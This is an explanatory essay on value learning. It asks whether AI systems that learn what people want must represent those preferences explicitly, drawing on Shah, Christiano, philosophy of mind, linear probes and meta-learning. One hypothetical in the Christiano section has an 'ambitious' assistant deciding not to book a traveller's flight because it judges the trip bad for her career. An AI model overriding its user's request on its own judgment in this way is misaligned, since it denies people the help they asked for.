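# Implicit and explicit preferences: must a system that learns what people want represent what they want?

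## What is the dispute, and what must one know to follow it?

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a machine could learn what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings and instructions. The main motive is that people are poor at writing down their goals for a machine to follow. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, notes that even small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at using data to narrow a vast space of hypotheses, so it might find a goal that nobody could have written by hand.

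A machine can use such evidence by estimating the person's preferences, storing the estimate in a separate component, and choosing the action that scores best against it. Alternatively, training can shape the machine's behaviour until it fits what the person wants, without the builders designing any component to hold an estimate. The dispute is over whether a machine that becomes as able as a person through this second kind of training must end up inferring preferences anyway and, if so, whether it must also represent them.

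### Shah's passage and the three claims in it

The question comes from one paragraph of Shah's blog post *What is narrow value learning?* (10 January 2019). The post opens the third part of *Value Learning* (2018–2019), a sequence of posts on whether value learning is a feasible way to align AI with human wishes. The first part considers the project of giving an AI the correct utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. That project looks hard, so the second part revisits the arguments for using utility functions at all. By the third part, Shah has good reason to describe value learning without referring to utility functions.

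He does so by counting any method as narrow value learning if it produces the behaviour people want in some domain, regardless of what, if anything, it infers along the way. Shah says he chose this definition to include two families of methods. In imitation learning, a system copies what a supervisor does. In meta-learning, a system trains on many tasks so that it can quickly work out which task it now faces and perform it. Both can produce the behaviour people want, he writes, "without having an explicit representation of 'preferences'". He then adds, without giving an argument, that every method which "scales to human intelligence" will in practice need to infer preferences, "though perhaps implicitly".

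Three claims are easy to run together here:

(a) A sufficiently competent system must infer what people want.

(b) It may do so implicitly, with no component designed to hold the result.

(c) It must represent what people want explicitly.

Shah asserts that competent systems must infer preferences, but he allows that they may do it implicitly. He does not assert that they must represent preferences explicitly, though his "perhaps" leaves open that the methods that reach human ability will turn out to have a component for preferences.

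The slide from inferring to representing is tempting because "infer" suggests a conclusion, and a conclusion suggests a place where the system keeps it. But the two come apart in both directions. A booking website that asks a customer to tick "price matters more to me than time" holds an explicit entry about her preferences and has inferred nothing. An assistant that has adjusted to the same customer over many bookings may have extracted the same fact from her choices and hold it nowhere that its builders could point to. (What it takes for a representation to count as explicit is itself open to argument.)

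In his earlier post, Shah considers an AI that maximises a utility function, and he says that the function "must be an explicit part of the AI", whether the builders write it by hand or the AI learns it from data. He adopts this modelling assumption "by fiat" to see where it leads, though someone who read only this post could think that he holds the explicit view. He mentions that others often justify the assumption with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. But the theorem describes a pattern in choices, and an agent could show that pattern without storing a utility function.

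### One traveller and four ways to learn her tastes

Suppose an assistant books flights for a traveller whose tastes it does not know. She may care mostly about price, travel time, or avoiding a change of planes. The preference parameter, θ, specifies what she wants, and the assistant never observes it. The history, h, is everything the assistant has observed so far, including her past bookings.

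A policy is a rule that takes the history and today's list of flights and returns a booking. A reward function is a rule that scores each flight by how much she would want it. In a very simple version,

r(flight) = −(θ_price × price) − (θ_time × hours of travel),

so that a large θ_time describes someone who will pay to get home sooner. The policy tells the assistant what to do. The reward function only ranks the options, and the assistant still has to search the list for the best one. In exchange, anyone who can open up this reward function can read off how the assistant thinks she trades money against time. A policy offers no such guarantee.

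**Behavioural cloning** is the simplest form of imitation. Each past trip provides a pair made up of the flights on offer and the flight the traveller took. Training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the flights she took, just as an image classifier learns to give high probability to the right label. The method needs no hypothesis about why she chose them. As Shah notes, imitation limits a system to the performance of its supervisor. If the traveller never thinks to check fares from a nearby airport, a faithful copy of her won't check them either.

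**Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores highly on it. For the flight assistant, IRL starts with an assumption about how her choices relate to her wants, such as that she usually picks the flight she likes best. The assistant then finds the θ that makes her recorded bookings most likely under that assumption and uses it to score new flights.

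The inference depends heavily on the assumed link between what people want and what they do. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah agreed with the host Daniel Filan's summary that the system watches what people do to work out what they are trying to do, which requires working out how they are trying to do it. Shah's example of the difficulty was hyperbolic discounting, a bias that leads people to discount the future more heavily than could plausibly be rational. A traveller with this bias might put off booking until fares have climbed. An assistant that assumes she chooses flawlessly will conclude that she does not much mind high fares.

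Cloning is simpler, but the hope, according to Shah, is that guessing the person's aims gives the system a head start, so that it learns from fewer examples and generalises a little further. A commenter under his post thought this understated the difference. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the system can reproduce X but not Y. A clone will do X half the time and spend the other half on failed attempts at Y. An IRL system can learn that X earns a decent reward, since the person would not otherwise do it, and stick to X. In the flight case, X might be a direct flight and Y an intricate itinerary with three separate tickets. The clone sometimes strands the traveller at a connection. The IRL system books the direct flight every time, which is less varied than what she does herself but gets her there. On this account, the two methods can keep behaving differently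 however much data they receive, as long as their capacity is finite.

**Learning from comparisons** replaces demonstrations with judgements. The assistant shows the traveller two itineraries and she says which she prefers, even if she could not have found either herself. Shah says that learning from preferences over behaviour can scale to superhuman performance because a supervisor can often tell whether behaviour suits her even when she could not produce it. The builders can use her answers to fit a separate reward function or to adjust the policy directly. The evidence is the same in both designs, but only the first has a part that anybody would label "preferences".

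**Meta-learning** is the hardest case to describe in ordinary vocabulary. The builders train one network on the bookings of many travellers. For each traveller, the network receives a short history and has to choose the next flight well. The builders then freeze the network and give it a few choices made by a new traveller, and its bookings shift towards cheap flights or quick ones accordingly. Shah calls this quick task identification, where the "task" is this particular traveller and the network has to identify it from h. The builders wrote no component for θ and never specified θ to the network, yet its bookings depend on the traveller's past choices in much the way they would if it had first estimated her tastes. This is the clearest instance of what Shah's word "implicitly" could mean.

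### Narrow and ambitious value learning

These methods differ in where they keep an estimate of what a person wants, if they keep one at all. A separate distinction is how far the learning has to extend. Neither distinction determines the other, which causes much confusion.

Ambitious value learning, as Shah describes it, tries to infer the underlying values by which people judge situations and use them to evaluate new ones. Because the aim is to exceed human performance, the system cannot just copy people and needs an account of where they go wrong. The task is hardest in situations that nobody has yet met, because people have not developed the criteria that the system is supposed to learn. Narrow value learning only requires the system to produce the behaviour people want in some domain, and nobody expects the result to carry over to novel circumstances.

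Shah classes nearly all IRL as narrow rather than ambitious, even though it infers a reward function. He notes that researchers often present IRL as a technique for imitation, and that the early algorithms were designed to match features of the demonstrations, not to exceed them. The few algorithms designed to work outside their training conditions are meant to generalise only modestly. So a system can have an explicit reward function and still be a narrow learner, and that function may be useless once the traveller asks for help with anything other than flights.

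Narrowness also comes in degrees. Shah ranks narrow learners by the range of inputs on which they give sensible results. An algorithm that learns what food someone likes ranks near the bottom. One that works out a person's life goals and helps her reach them in the short and long term ranks much higher. A learner at the top would behave well on every possible input, and it starts to resemble an ambitious learner.

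Shah admits, with some annoyance, that the resemblance is imperfect. He had defined ambitious value learning as working out what the best behaviour would be, and in discussing it he assumes unlimited computing power and data, even the ability to place people in simulated worlds with false memories to see what they would do. Narrow value learning, by contrast, concerns what a real system is observed to do. An ambitious learner could therefore have the right utility function and still act badly, for example by acting on it before the learning had finished. To turn the ambitious project into the most general narrow one, Shah has to add a practical way of getting the behaviour that the utility function calls for.

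### Christiano's different use of "narrow"

Shah took the word from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (October 2015) drew the contrast differently. For Christiano, an ambitious learner acquires a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. A narrow learner acquires her subgoals and instrumental values, the things she wants as means to something further. In his examples, the system learns that he is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and wants to avoid inconveniencing anyone, or that he is trying to fix a bug without introducing new ones.

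The flight assistant could act differently depending on which kind of learner it is. A narrow learner in Christiano's sense understands that the traveller needs to be in the other city by Tuesday noon and would hate to arrive exhausted. It may correct a mistake that she would recognise as one, such as choosing a connection too short to make. An ambitious learner might conclude that the trip serves a career she will come to regret, and so decide not to book a flight.

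Christiano concedes that the narrow approach looks too weak for the long run, since a clever enough machine could make much better plans than people do, and people will want to use them. But he thinks the approach can achieve more than it first appears. Some instrumental goals are very general, such as staying in effective control of one's AI systems and coming to understand better what one wants. A machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue those goals without settling any deep question about what is ultimately good. Inferred preferences could also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes, and people with good assistants might form very sophisticated plans themselves. Learning the general goals, however, would be much harder than learning a preference for aisle seats. Christiano says the learner would need a robust formulation of concepts like "meaningful control".

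Shah uses "narrow" to describe the range of situations in which a system behaves well, while Christiano uses it to describe which of a person's goals the system learns. A reader raised this mismatch in the comments under Shah's post, pointing out that behavioural cloning and approval-directed agents (systems that take whatever action they expect their overseer to rate most highly) both count as narrow value learning under Shah's definition. Neither would qualify under Christiano's, because neither is designed to learn anyone's goals.

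Shah agreed that his own definition covered both designs, but he would have counted them under Christiano's too, because a sufficiently good clone or approval-directed agent "would need to learn instrumental goals and values" to work effectively in a domain. He said he had reused the term on purpose because he saw the two definitions as different ways of pointing at the same thing.

The reply matters because it relies on the claim in dispute, that good imitation requires a system to pick up the goals behind the behaviour. If the claim is true, Shah's definition and Christiano's cover roughly the same systems, at least among capable ones. If it is false, Shah's definition also covers machines that do what people want without having learned anything about what people want. Shah's comfort with the double usage is therefore a sign of how firmly he believed that competent systems must infer preferences,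 but it gives no independent support for that belief.

### What "human intelligence" might mean

Whether the belief is right depends on the phrase "scales to human intelligence", which Shah leaves undefined. It could mean that a method matches a person within a single domain, matches a person across many domains, or is as good as a person at helping somebody it has just met. The claim that such a method must infer preferences has a different strength in each case.

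The claim looks false if it is about a single domain. A program can play chess better than any person by pursuing a goal that its builders fixed in advance and that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. Even in flight booking, one line of code is enough for a traveller who always takes the same Friday flight home. A defender could reply that most travellers are less predictable, and that a clone which chooses correctly from every new list of flights must have learned how the traveller weighs money against time. That is plausible, but it depends on the lists being varied, so the reply offers little support for the claim in a domain where the same few situations recur.

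The claim is more interesting when the system must work across many domains. Suppose the assistant has to book flights, then find a hotel, then rearrange a week of meetings after a cancellation. For much of this it has no past choice of hers to copy, but her dislike of late nights and her care with money carry over from one task to the next. A system that could not extract something like this would have to learn each domain from scratch. This is probably why Shah says "in practice", although he does not spell out the reasoning, and it falls short of a proof. It also leaves unclear whose preferences the system must infer. A machine could be competent at law, medicine and programming with a good general idea of what people tend to want, acquired once in training, without ever learning anything about the individual user.

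The inference claim is hardest to deny when a system helps an unfamiliar person. Suppose two travellers make the same request on the same day, but one would want the cheap flight and the other the quick one. An assistant that books the same flight for both fails at least one of them. To serve both, it must base its booking on something that distinguishes them, and all it has is their histories. So its policy must respond to the history h in a way that tracks the preferences θ, which is already inference in a loose sense of the word. The ways around this are not very impressive. The assistant could avoid the inference by listing every flight and leaving the traveller to choose. It could also ask her what she wants, but it would then have to interpret her answer, which is now part of h.

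This argument establishes the claim easily, but only in a weak sense. It shows that information about the traveller's wants has to get from her history into her booking, but not that the system ever holds that information in a form that someone could find, read or correct.

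## When does a system count as representing a preference explicitly?

A flight assistant can respond to a traveller's history even if nobody can say where, or whether, it keeps a record of her tastes. Whether it represents those tastes depends on what counts as representing something, and what counts as doing so explicitly. Philosophers of mind debated this question about a much simpler machine in the 1970s and 1980s.

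### A chess program and its queen

In "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977), Daniel Dennett recalled talking to the designer of a chess program, who complained about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark had practical value, because anyone who believed it could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet for all the explicit representation in the rival program, Dennett wrote, nothing in it meant roughly "I should get my queen out early". (The designer said what the program thinks it should do, not what it wants, but the same puzzle arises for wants.)

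Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, began his reply by asking where to look for a representation. A running chess program may represent queens even if its code never mentions them. Suppose one line says that, in certain circumstances, the program should set the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, the running program will write itself the goal of deploying the queen. Cummins set this case aside as boring because the goal is represented, but his advice to look at the running system matters for a learned one. The frozen flight assistant's weights (the numbers that training set) are the same for every traveller, so they can't hold this new traveller's θ. If the network holds θ, it does so in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing her history.

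Cummins then described ways for the queen to come out early without any such goal:

- The program considers its low-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring routine favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, so it reaches the queen too soon.

- The program has poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that consist of lefts, rights and parked cars. The directions get a visitor there, but nobody could work out the address from them without following them or tracing them on a map.

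- The program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and executes it. It no more represents this instruction, Cummins says, than a rubber band represents a rule about stretching when pulled.

Even in the last case, he resists saying that the program believes it should deploy its queen. Knowledge or belief requires at least a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence.

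A flight assistant could rely on its surroundings in the same way. Suppose it always books the first result on a website that lists the cheapest flights first. A thrifty traveller will think it understands her. When the website starts sorting by departure time instead, the assistant will book the earliest flight, even if it is expensive.

### Does a real attitude need a token?

Dennett was comfortable with the designer's remark because he held that a system is a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Jerry Fodor held the stricter view that when a thought causes behaviour, the system must contain a token of the thought's content, meaning a particular physical symbol whose form causes the behaviour. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes Fodor's motto, "No intentional causation without explicit representation".

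Fodor did not require a system to write down every rule it follows. A system that had to consult a written rule before applying any rule could never start, so some rules must be wired in. He could therefore accept that the chess program brings its queen out early without a written goal of doing so, but he had to deny that a thought about the queen caused the move. A flight assistant meets Dennett's standard if crediting it with an estimate of its user's tastes predicts its bookings well, while Fodor's standard requires finding that estimate inside the assistant.

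Fodor's standard usefully distinguishes an assistant that tracks the traveller from one that relies on the website's sort order. Its weakness is that it requires symbols with a stable, self-contained form. Steiner objects that brains don't appear to store contents this way, since the same neurons take part in many patterns. He adds that in neural networks, background knowledge in the connection weights can affect processing without having its own symbol. Defenders of the symbolic view reply that these are details of implementation. Steiner thinks this reply fails because whether a content is explicitly present depends partly on how the system physically stores it.

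Dennett later drew a finer distinction, set out in Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A system represents something *explicitly* if it physically stores an item with that meaning and can interpret and use it. It represents something *implicitly* if that thing follows logically from what it represents explicitly. If it stores "she takes the cheapest flight" and "the 7 a.m. flight is the cheapest", it implicitly represents that she will take the 7 a.m. flight. It represents something *tacitly* if the knowledge is built into how it works. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which answers "4" to "2 + 2" without looking up a rule of arithmetic, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to the rules.

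An assistant that is "implicit" in Shah's sense may not be implicit in Dennett's, because it may store no facts from which a traveller's tastes follow logically. Dennett's "tacit" is often the closer word, but it fits the network's general skill at adapting to travellers better than its estimate of one particular traveller, which it might compute afresh for each booking.

Spitzer argues that tacit representations are real representations. She uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's standard, under which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. A calculator's circuits meet both conditions. She also says that whatever serves to convey information is a representation of some sort. That usage is too broad to help much here, because any assistant that serves two different travellers well would represent their preferences by definition, and we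 still wouldn't know whether there was anything to inspect.

### Explicitness as ease of use

People tend to model explicitness on printed words, which have a definite place, keep their meaning when moved, mean something determinate, and are immediately intelligible to a reader. David Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, gave priority to immediate intelligibility. In a passage that Steiner quotes, Kirsh says explicitness depends less on how information is laid out in a structure than on how quickly a system can access and use it.

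For example, the flight assistant's log of forty bookings contains evidence of how the traveller trades money against time, but extracting the trade-off means fitting a model to all forty, and the work grows with the log. A stored entry θ_time = 0.8 takes one step to read, however long she has been a customer. Kirsh emphasized that the time needed to read a symbol stays constant in this way. Explicitness comes in degrees, because there are many intermediate cases between the log and the stored entry, such as a table of her average spending by route.

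Whether a representation is explicit also depends on who or what reads it. Information that a network's next layer can use immediately may be unintelligible to an engineer looking at the same numbers. Conversely, Cummins points out that a chess program's code may sit on a disk where the operating system reads it, but that doesn't make it a representation for the chess program. For someone who wants to correct an assistant's view of her, the relevant reader is a person.

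Steiner raises good objections to defining explicitness by availability alone. Some information is used only inside a specialised part of a system, where other parts can't reach it. For example, a component that rejects connections shorter than fifty minutes might hold a distinct estimate of how much the traveller fears missing a plane, but use it only to reject those connections. Defining explicitness by availability also blurs the difference between information that a system could retrieve and information that is active now. Steiner proposes that a content is explicit when a distinct structure whose function is to carry it is active. The structure may be spread over many units and share them with other structures, as long as it doesn't coincide entirely with another one. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also proposes a middle position, which keeps a structural requirement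 but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

### Five tests

These philosophers describe different properties, and a system can have some without the others. Testing for each property separately is more useful than settling on one definition.

- **Explicit by design.** Did the builders put in a component to hold the estimate? A customer profile with a field marked "prefers quick flights" passes. If the booking code never reads that field, the profile fails the test of causal use.

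- **Decodable.** Can a simple classifier read the preference from the network's activations? Suppose one network predicts both which flight a customer will take and which newsletter she will open. Its activations may reveal that she hates early mornings, while only the newsletter prediction depends on this. The information is decodable, but the network doesn't use it in booking flights.

- **Causally used.** If researchers alter the decodable information, does behaviour change as its content predicts? An assistant passes if making its activations resemble those for an impatient traveller leads it to book quicker flights. If the same change has no effect when it chooses her a hotel, the estimate isn't reusable for that purpose.

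- **Reusable for a new purpose.** Can the system apply the information to a task other than the one for which it learned it? An assistant that learned impatience from flight bookings passes if it then picks hotels close to the station. It may have no designed component for impatience and no ability to produce a sentence about it.

- **Stated in words.** Can the system say what the preference is? A chatbot might tell the traveller "you would rather save time than money" and then book the cheapest itinerary, with two changes. It passes this test and fails on causal use.

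The reuse test draws partly on Andy Clark, who, according to Steiner, added variety of use to ease of use as a second dimension of explicitness. An example from Cummins shows why variety matters. An expert repairer may follow the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug". A novice may instead believe that an unplugged appliance won't start, and work out what to do from that. The expert will be faster. But somebody who wants the appliance to stay off can work out from the novice's belief that she should unplug it, whereas the expert's rule doesn't help her. Similarly, "book the quicker flight if it costs at most £40 more" is less adaptable than "an hour of her time is worth £40 to her".

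Being able to state a preference is different from representing it explicitly. Steiner distinguishes between representing a content explicitly and knowing it explicitly, and treats verbal report as evidence of explicit knowledge. A person may choose wines consistently without being able to explain her taste.

Only the first test depends on the builders' intentions. An implicit learner fails this test by definition but could pass all the others. Fodor's criterion, without the requirement of symbolic form, comes closest to requiring causal use.

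### How a probe works, and what it can find by accident

Suppose researchers have a thousand travellers whose tastes they know, perhaps because they simulated them. They feed each history to the frozen network and record the activations at one layer, a list **a** of perhaps several thousand numbers. A linear probe then computes

score = **w** · **a** + b,

which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The researchers adjust **w** and b until travellers who care most about time get high scores and those who care most about price get low ones. Then they try the probe on travellers it has not met. If half of them care most about time and the probe classifies 90 per cent correctly, the activations carry information about the preference, in a form that one weighted sum can extract.

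An obvious objection is that a flexible enough probe could find preferences the assistant hasn't worked out. If the researchers replaced the weighted sum with a large neural network, the network could work out each traveller's tastes from scratch, provided that the activations still carried a record of her bookings. It could do the same with the raw log. The researchers would then have built their own preference learner and wrongly credited the assistant with its results. On Kirsh's measure, the probe would be doing the computation that an explicit representation should make unnecessary.

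Keeping the probe linear limits this. The restriction is reasonable because each layer of a typical network, like a linear probe, begins by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. Researchers can also train the same probe on the raw history, or on the activations of an untrained network, to check whether the preference is easier to read from the trained network.

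A control task checks for memorisation. The researchers assign each traveller a label by tossing a coin, train the probe to recover the labels from some of her trips, and test it on the others. The label has nothing to do with her tastes, so the probe can succeed only by learning to recognise individual travellers. They split the trips in the same way for the real labels to keep the comparison fair. If the probe scores 92 per cent on real preferences and 88 per cent on coin tosses, the first score is little evidence that it is detecting preferences. Scores of 90 and 55 would be much stronger evidence.

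Passing a control task does not show that the probe detects the preference itself. If most of the impatient travellers in the data are on business, the probe may have learned to detect business trips instead. The researchers would need data on impatient holidaymakers and patient business travellers to tell the difference. A probe's failure to find the preference is also inconclusive, because the network may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

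### What an intervention adds

A probe leaves the network's behaviour untouched, so it can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. In an activation intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running and watch what it does next. One method is to add a multiple of the probe's weights,

**a**′ = **a** + α**w**,

where α sets the size and direction of the push. Another is to copy activations from a run on an impatient traveller into a run on a thrifty one. If the activations carry a usable estimate of impatience, the thrifty traveller's bookings should shift towards quick flights, and her preference for aisle seats should stay much as it was. Bookings that merely become erratic don't count. Nor does a shift that a random push of the same size would also produce.

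This answers much of the objection to probes, since a preference that existed only in the probe's calculations would give researchers no reliable way to steer the network. But interventions can mislead too. A large push may produce activations that never occur in normal use, so the network's response may differ from how it ordinarily chooses. The direction **w** may also carry several traits at once. If an intervention has no effect, the network may have a second copy of the information that the researchers left unchanged. The evidence is stronger when small changes in either direction along **w** have the expected effect, and when removing the information makes the bookings less sensitive to the traveller's tastes. Researchers have used both probes and interventions to look for information about users inside language models.

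### Could the inside of a system leave its values open?

Suppose researchers have found activations that lead the assistant to book short journeys, and intervening on them works perfectly. The researchers label these activations "she values her time", but that is their interpretation. The same activations might represent a dislike of aeroplanes, or a wish to be home before the children are asleep, if these preferences went together in every trip the network saw.

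Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises a general version of this worry. He says that looking at a machine's state is typically not enough to determine the particular content of its values, especially in neural networks, and he connects this with the old problem of how anything physical can have mental content. He also discusses the chess program AlphaZero, which learned to value its queen above its knights, but only because queens usually help to win games. It will sacrifice the queen when that leads to a win. Someone who found a high internal score for the queen and looked no further could therefore mistake a means for an end.

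Dretske's standard makes the problem worse for anyone who looks only at activations. By his standard, a state represents whatever training or design gave it the function of carrying information about, so two identical states with different histories could represent different things. Cummins's directions to his house raise a similar problem, because where they lead depends on the streets as well as the directions.

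Even if the objection is right, probes and interventions can still show that a state distinguishes travellers and changes bookings. They can't establish what the state is about. That remains a hypothesis, which researchers can test with cases where the candidate interpretations predict different choices, such as a fast train that saves the traveller no time but spares her the aeroplane. Petersen himself accepts a functionalist account, on which a system's values depend on how its inputs, internal processing and outputs fit together. This makes the reuse test more important than it first appears, because a label that fits only flight bookings is compatible with many different wants, and each new kind of task on which it predicts the system's choices rules out some of them.

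## How can a system infer preferences that no component stores?

Training can make an assistant's bookings track each traveller's tastes even though θ never appears in the data, the network's design or the score that training improves. A short probability argument shows why, using a population with only two kinds of traveller.

### One prediction, reached in two ways

Suppose half of all travellers are thrifty and take the cheaper of two flights with probability 0.9. The other half are impatient and take it with probability 0.2. Nobody changes type, and if you know a traveller's type, her past choices don't help you predict her next one. The assistant has to predict whether a new traveller will take the cheaper flight.

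Anyone who knew these figures could use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Before the traveller has chosen anything, the chance that she takes the cheap flight is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If she takes it, the probability that she is thrifty rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.55 = 0.818. The chance that she takes the cheap flight next time is therefore

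0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.773.

A second cheap choice raises the probability that she is thrifty to 0.953 and the predicted chance of a third to 0.867. The general formula is

p(a | h) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) × p(a | h, θ).

The probability that a person with history h chooses a is an average, over every possible set of tastes θ, of how likely someone with those tastes is to choose a. Each set of tastes is weighted by its probability given the history, p(θ | h), and these weights are called the posterior.

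Now suppose a clerk has records of three choices by each of 2,000 travellers, but has never heard of thrifty and impatient types. The clerk groups the travellers by what they have chosen so far and counts how many in each group take the cheap flight next. If the sample matches the probabilities exactly, the result is this table:

| Choices so far | Travellers with this history | Share who take the cheap flight next | Probability of being thrifty |
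|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,000 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| cheap | 1,100 | 0.773 | 0.818 |
| quick | 900 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| cheap, cheap | 850 | 0.867 | 0.953 |
| cheap, quick | 250 | 0.452 | 0.360 |
| quick, cheap | 250 | 0.452 | 0.360 |
| quick, quick | 650 | 0.211 | 0.015 |

The clerk could not fill in the last column because nobody recorded the types, yet the predictions in the third column match those from Bayes' rule. Of the 1,100 travellers who took the cheap flight first, 900 are thrifty, so grouping the records by first choice already changes the mix of types as Bayes' rule would. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe such training examples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule".

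### Why training arrives at these numbers

A table soon becomes impractical, since forty choices between two flights can produce more than a trillion different histories. A network instead learns a function from histories to predictions. Training typically uses log loss, which is −log q when the network gave probability q to the choice the traveller then made, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

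Consider travellers with no history, 55 per cent of whom take the cheap flight. If the network predicts a cheap choice with probability q, its average loss is

−[0.55 log q + 0.45 log(1 − q)].

This is lowest when 0.55/q = 0.45/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.55. The same reasoning applies to every other history, so the predictor with the lowest possible loss gives the true share in every row of the table. Those shares equal Σ_θ p(θ | h) p(a | h, θ), whether or not anyone has thought of θ.

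Ortega and colleagues prove this for sequences in general. In their procedure, a program draws a value of θ at random, generates a sequence from it, and scores the network's prediction at each step. The loss depends on the sequence but not on θ, so the network can do well only by averaging over the values of θ that fit what it has received so far.

The result describes the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. To reach it, the network has to be able to express the optimal function and have enough data, and the training algorithm has to find the right weights. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimum.

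Even the optimal predictor adapts to some people faster than to others. The mixture assigns a history at least p(θ) times the probability that a predictor who knew the true θ would assign it. The total extra log loss from not knowing θ is therefore at most −log₂ p(θ) bits, however long the history grows. This bound is one bit for our two equally common types and about ten bits for a type that makes up one traveller in a thousand, so the predictor may need much more evidence before it predicts the rarer traveller's choices well.

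### From predicting a choice to making a helpful one

An accurate prediction of what the traveller will do is not enough to decide what the assistant should book, because it includes her mistakes and leaves out how much each outcome matters to her. Suppose travellers score each booking out of ten. Thrifty travellers give the cheap flight 10 and the quick one 8, while impatient travellers give the quick flight 10 and the cheap one 0.

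A second table can hold the average score that each kind of booking received after each history. The assistant then makes the booking with the higher average. After one cheap choice, the cheap flight averages 8.2 and the quick one 8.4, so the assistant books the quick flight, although there is a 77 per cent chance that she would have picked the cheap one herself. After two cheap choices the averages are 9.5 and 8.1, and the assistant switches to the cheap flight. Each average equals

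Q(h, a) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) × r(a, θ),

where r(a, θ) is the score that someone with tastes θ gives to booking a. As before, the posterior affects the result without appearing in the table. A network that trains to predict scores with squared error settles on these averages for much the same reason that log loss leads it to the true shares.

The training bookings must be chosen using no information about the traveller beyond h. If human agents who knew each traveller well had made them, they would have booked cheap flights for every thrifty traveller and fast ones for every impatient traveller. Both kinds of booking would then average 10 after every history, and the table would be useless. In the procedures that Ortega and colleagues describe, the network chooses the actions during training, so they carry no private information about θ.

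Experts who know θ can still help if they only supply the target answers for the loss. A network trained with log loss to match those answers learns to choose each option with the posterior probability that it is the right one. After seeing the traveller choose a cheap flight once, it would book the cheap flight 82 per cent of the time and the quick flight 18 per cent. This is Thompson sampling, a standard strategy for acting under uncertainty. Training on reward instead leads to the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward given the population and the history. Over a series of bookings, that policy will sometimes try a flight partly to learn how the traveller reacts.

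Scores also weaken the claim that nothing stores preferences. The finished network may have no component for θ, but during training somebody or something had to rate each booking for each traveller. That information was explicit somewhere, even if the builders later discarded it.

### How a network learns to adapt

The method that best fits Shah's remark about quick task identification is memory-based meta-learning. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built a version of it from a recurrent network, a network with a memory that it updates at each step. The name refers to learning a reinforcement learning algorithm by means of reinforcement learning. Training runs as follows:

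1. A program draws a task at random. For the flight assistant, this would be a traveller.

2. The network starts with an empty memory and acts in that task for several episodes. At each step it receives the current situation, its own last action, the reward it earned, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.

3. The memory carries over from one episode to the next, so what happened in the first trip can affect the second.

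4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all these episodes together.

5. The program wipes the memory, draws another task, and repeats the process.

After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. The network has to use that memory because different tasks need different behaviour and nothing else indicates which task it is in. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) proposed a similar system in the same month, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They describe two learning algorithms: the one researchers used to set the weights, and another, which may be quite different, that the network's dynamics carry out. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes three parts of RL² as "implicit": the general knowledge in its weights, its fast adaptation, and its balance between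 exploring and exploiting. The network explores without being programmed to, because finding out about the task early brings more reward later.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, RL² won 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a Bayesian method that received the true distribution of payout rates. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² won 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same network to copy the Gittins method's choices, it performed just as well as that method. The network could therefore carry out a near-optimal strategy that reinforcement learning had failed to find, which illustrates the gap between the theorem and practice.

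### What the memory has to keep

A network with limited memory can't have a separate state for every long history, and it doesn't need one. In the flight table, "cheap, quick" and "quick, cheap" lead to the same prediction, because only the number of times the traveller has chosen each kind of flight matters. Statisticians call these counts a sufficient statistic, because knowing the full history would not improve the prediction. Ortega and colleagues show that the memory of an ideal meta-trained network must act as a sufficient statistic. They trained a small network to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases, and its memory states, when plotted, closely resembled a grid of the possible counts of heads and tails.

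A pair of counts doesn't look much like a preference, but it contains everything that this population's choices reveal about one. The log-odds that a traveller is thrifty are

1.50 × (number of cheap choices) − 2.08 × (number of quick choices).

This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe could read the log-odds exactly from a network that only counted, although her type would remain uncertain. It is hard to say whether such a network stores an estimate of her tastes or only her record, because the estimate here is a simple function of the record. The distinction becomes useful only when the evidence is messier. Forty bookings with different prices, times and connections do not reduce to a weighted sum in any obvious way. If θ_time were easy to read from a network given those bookings, the network would have done substantial processing beyond recording them.

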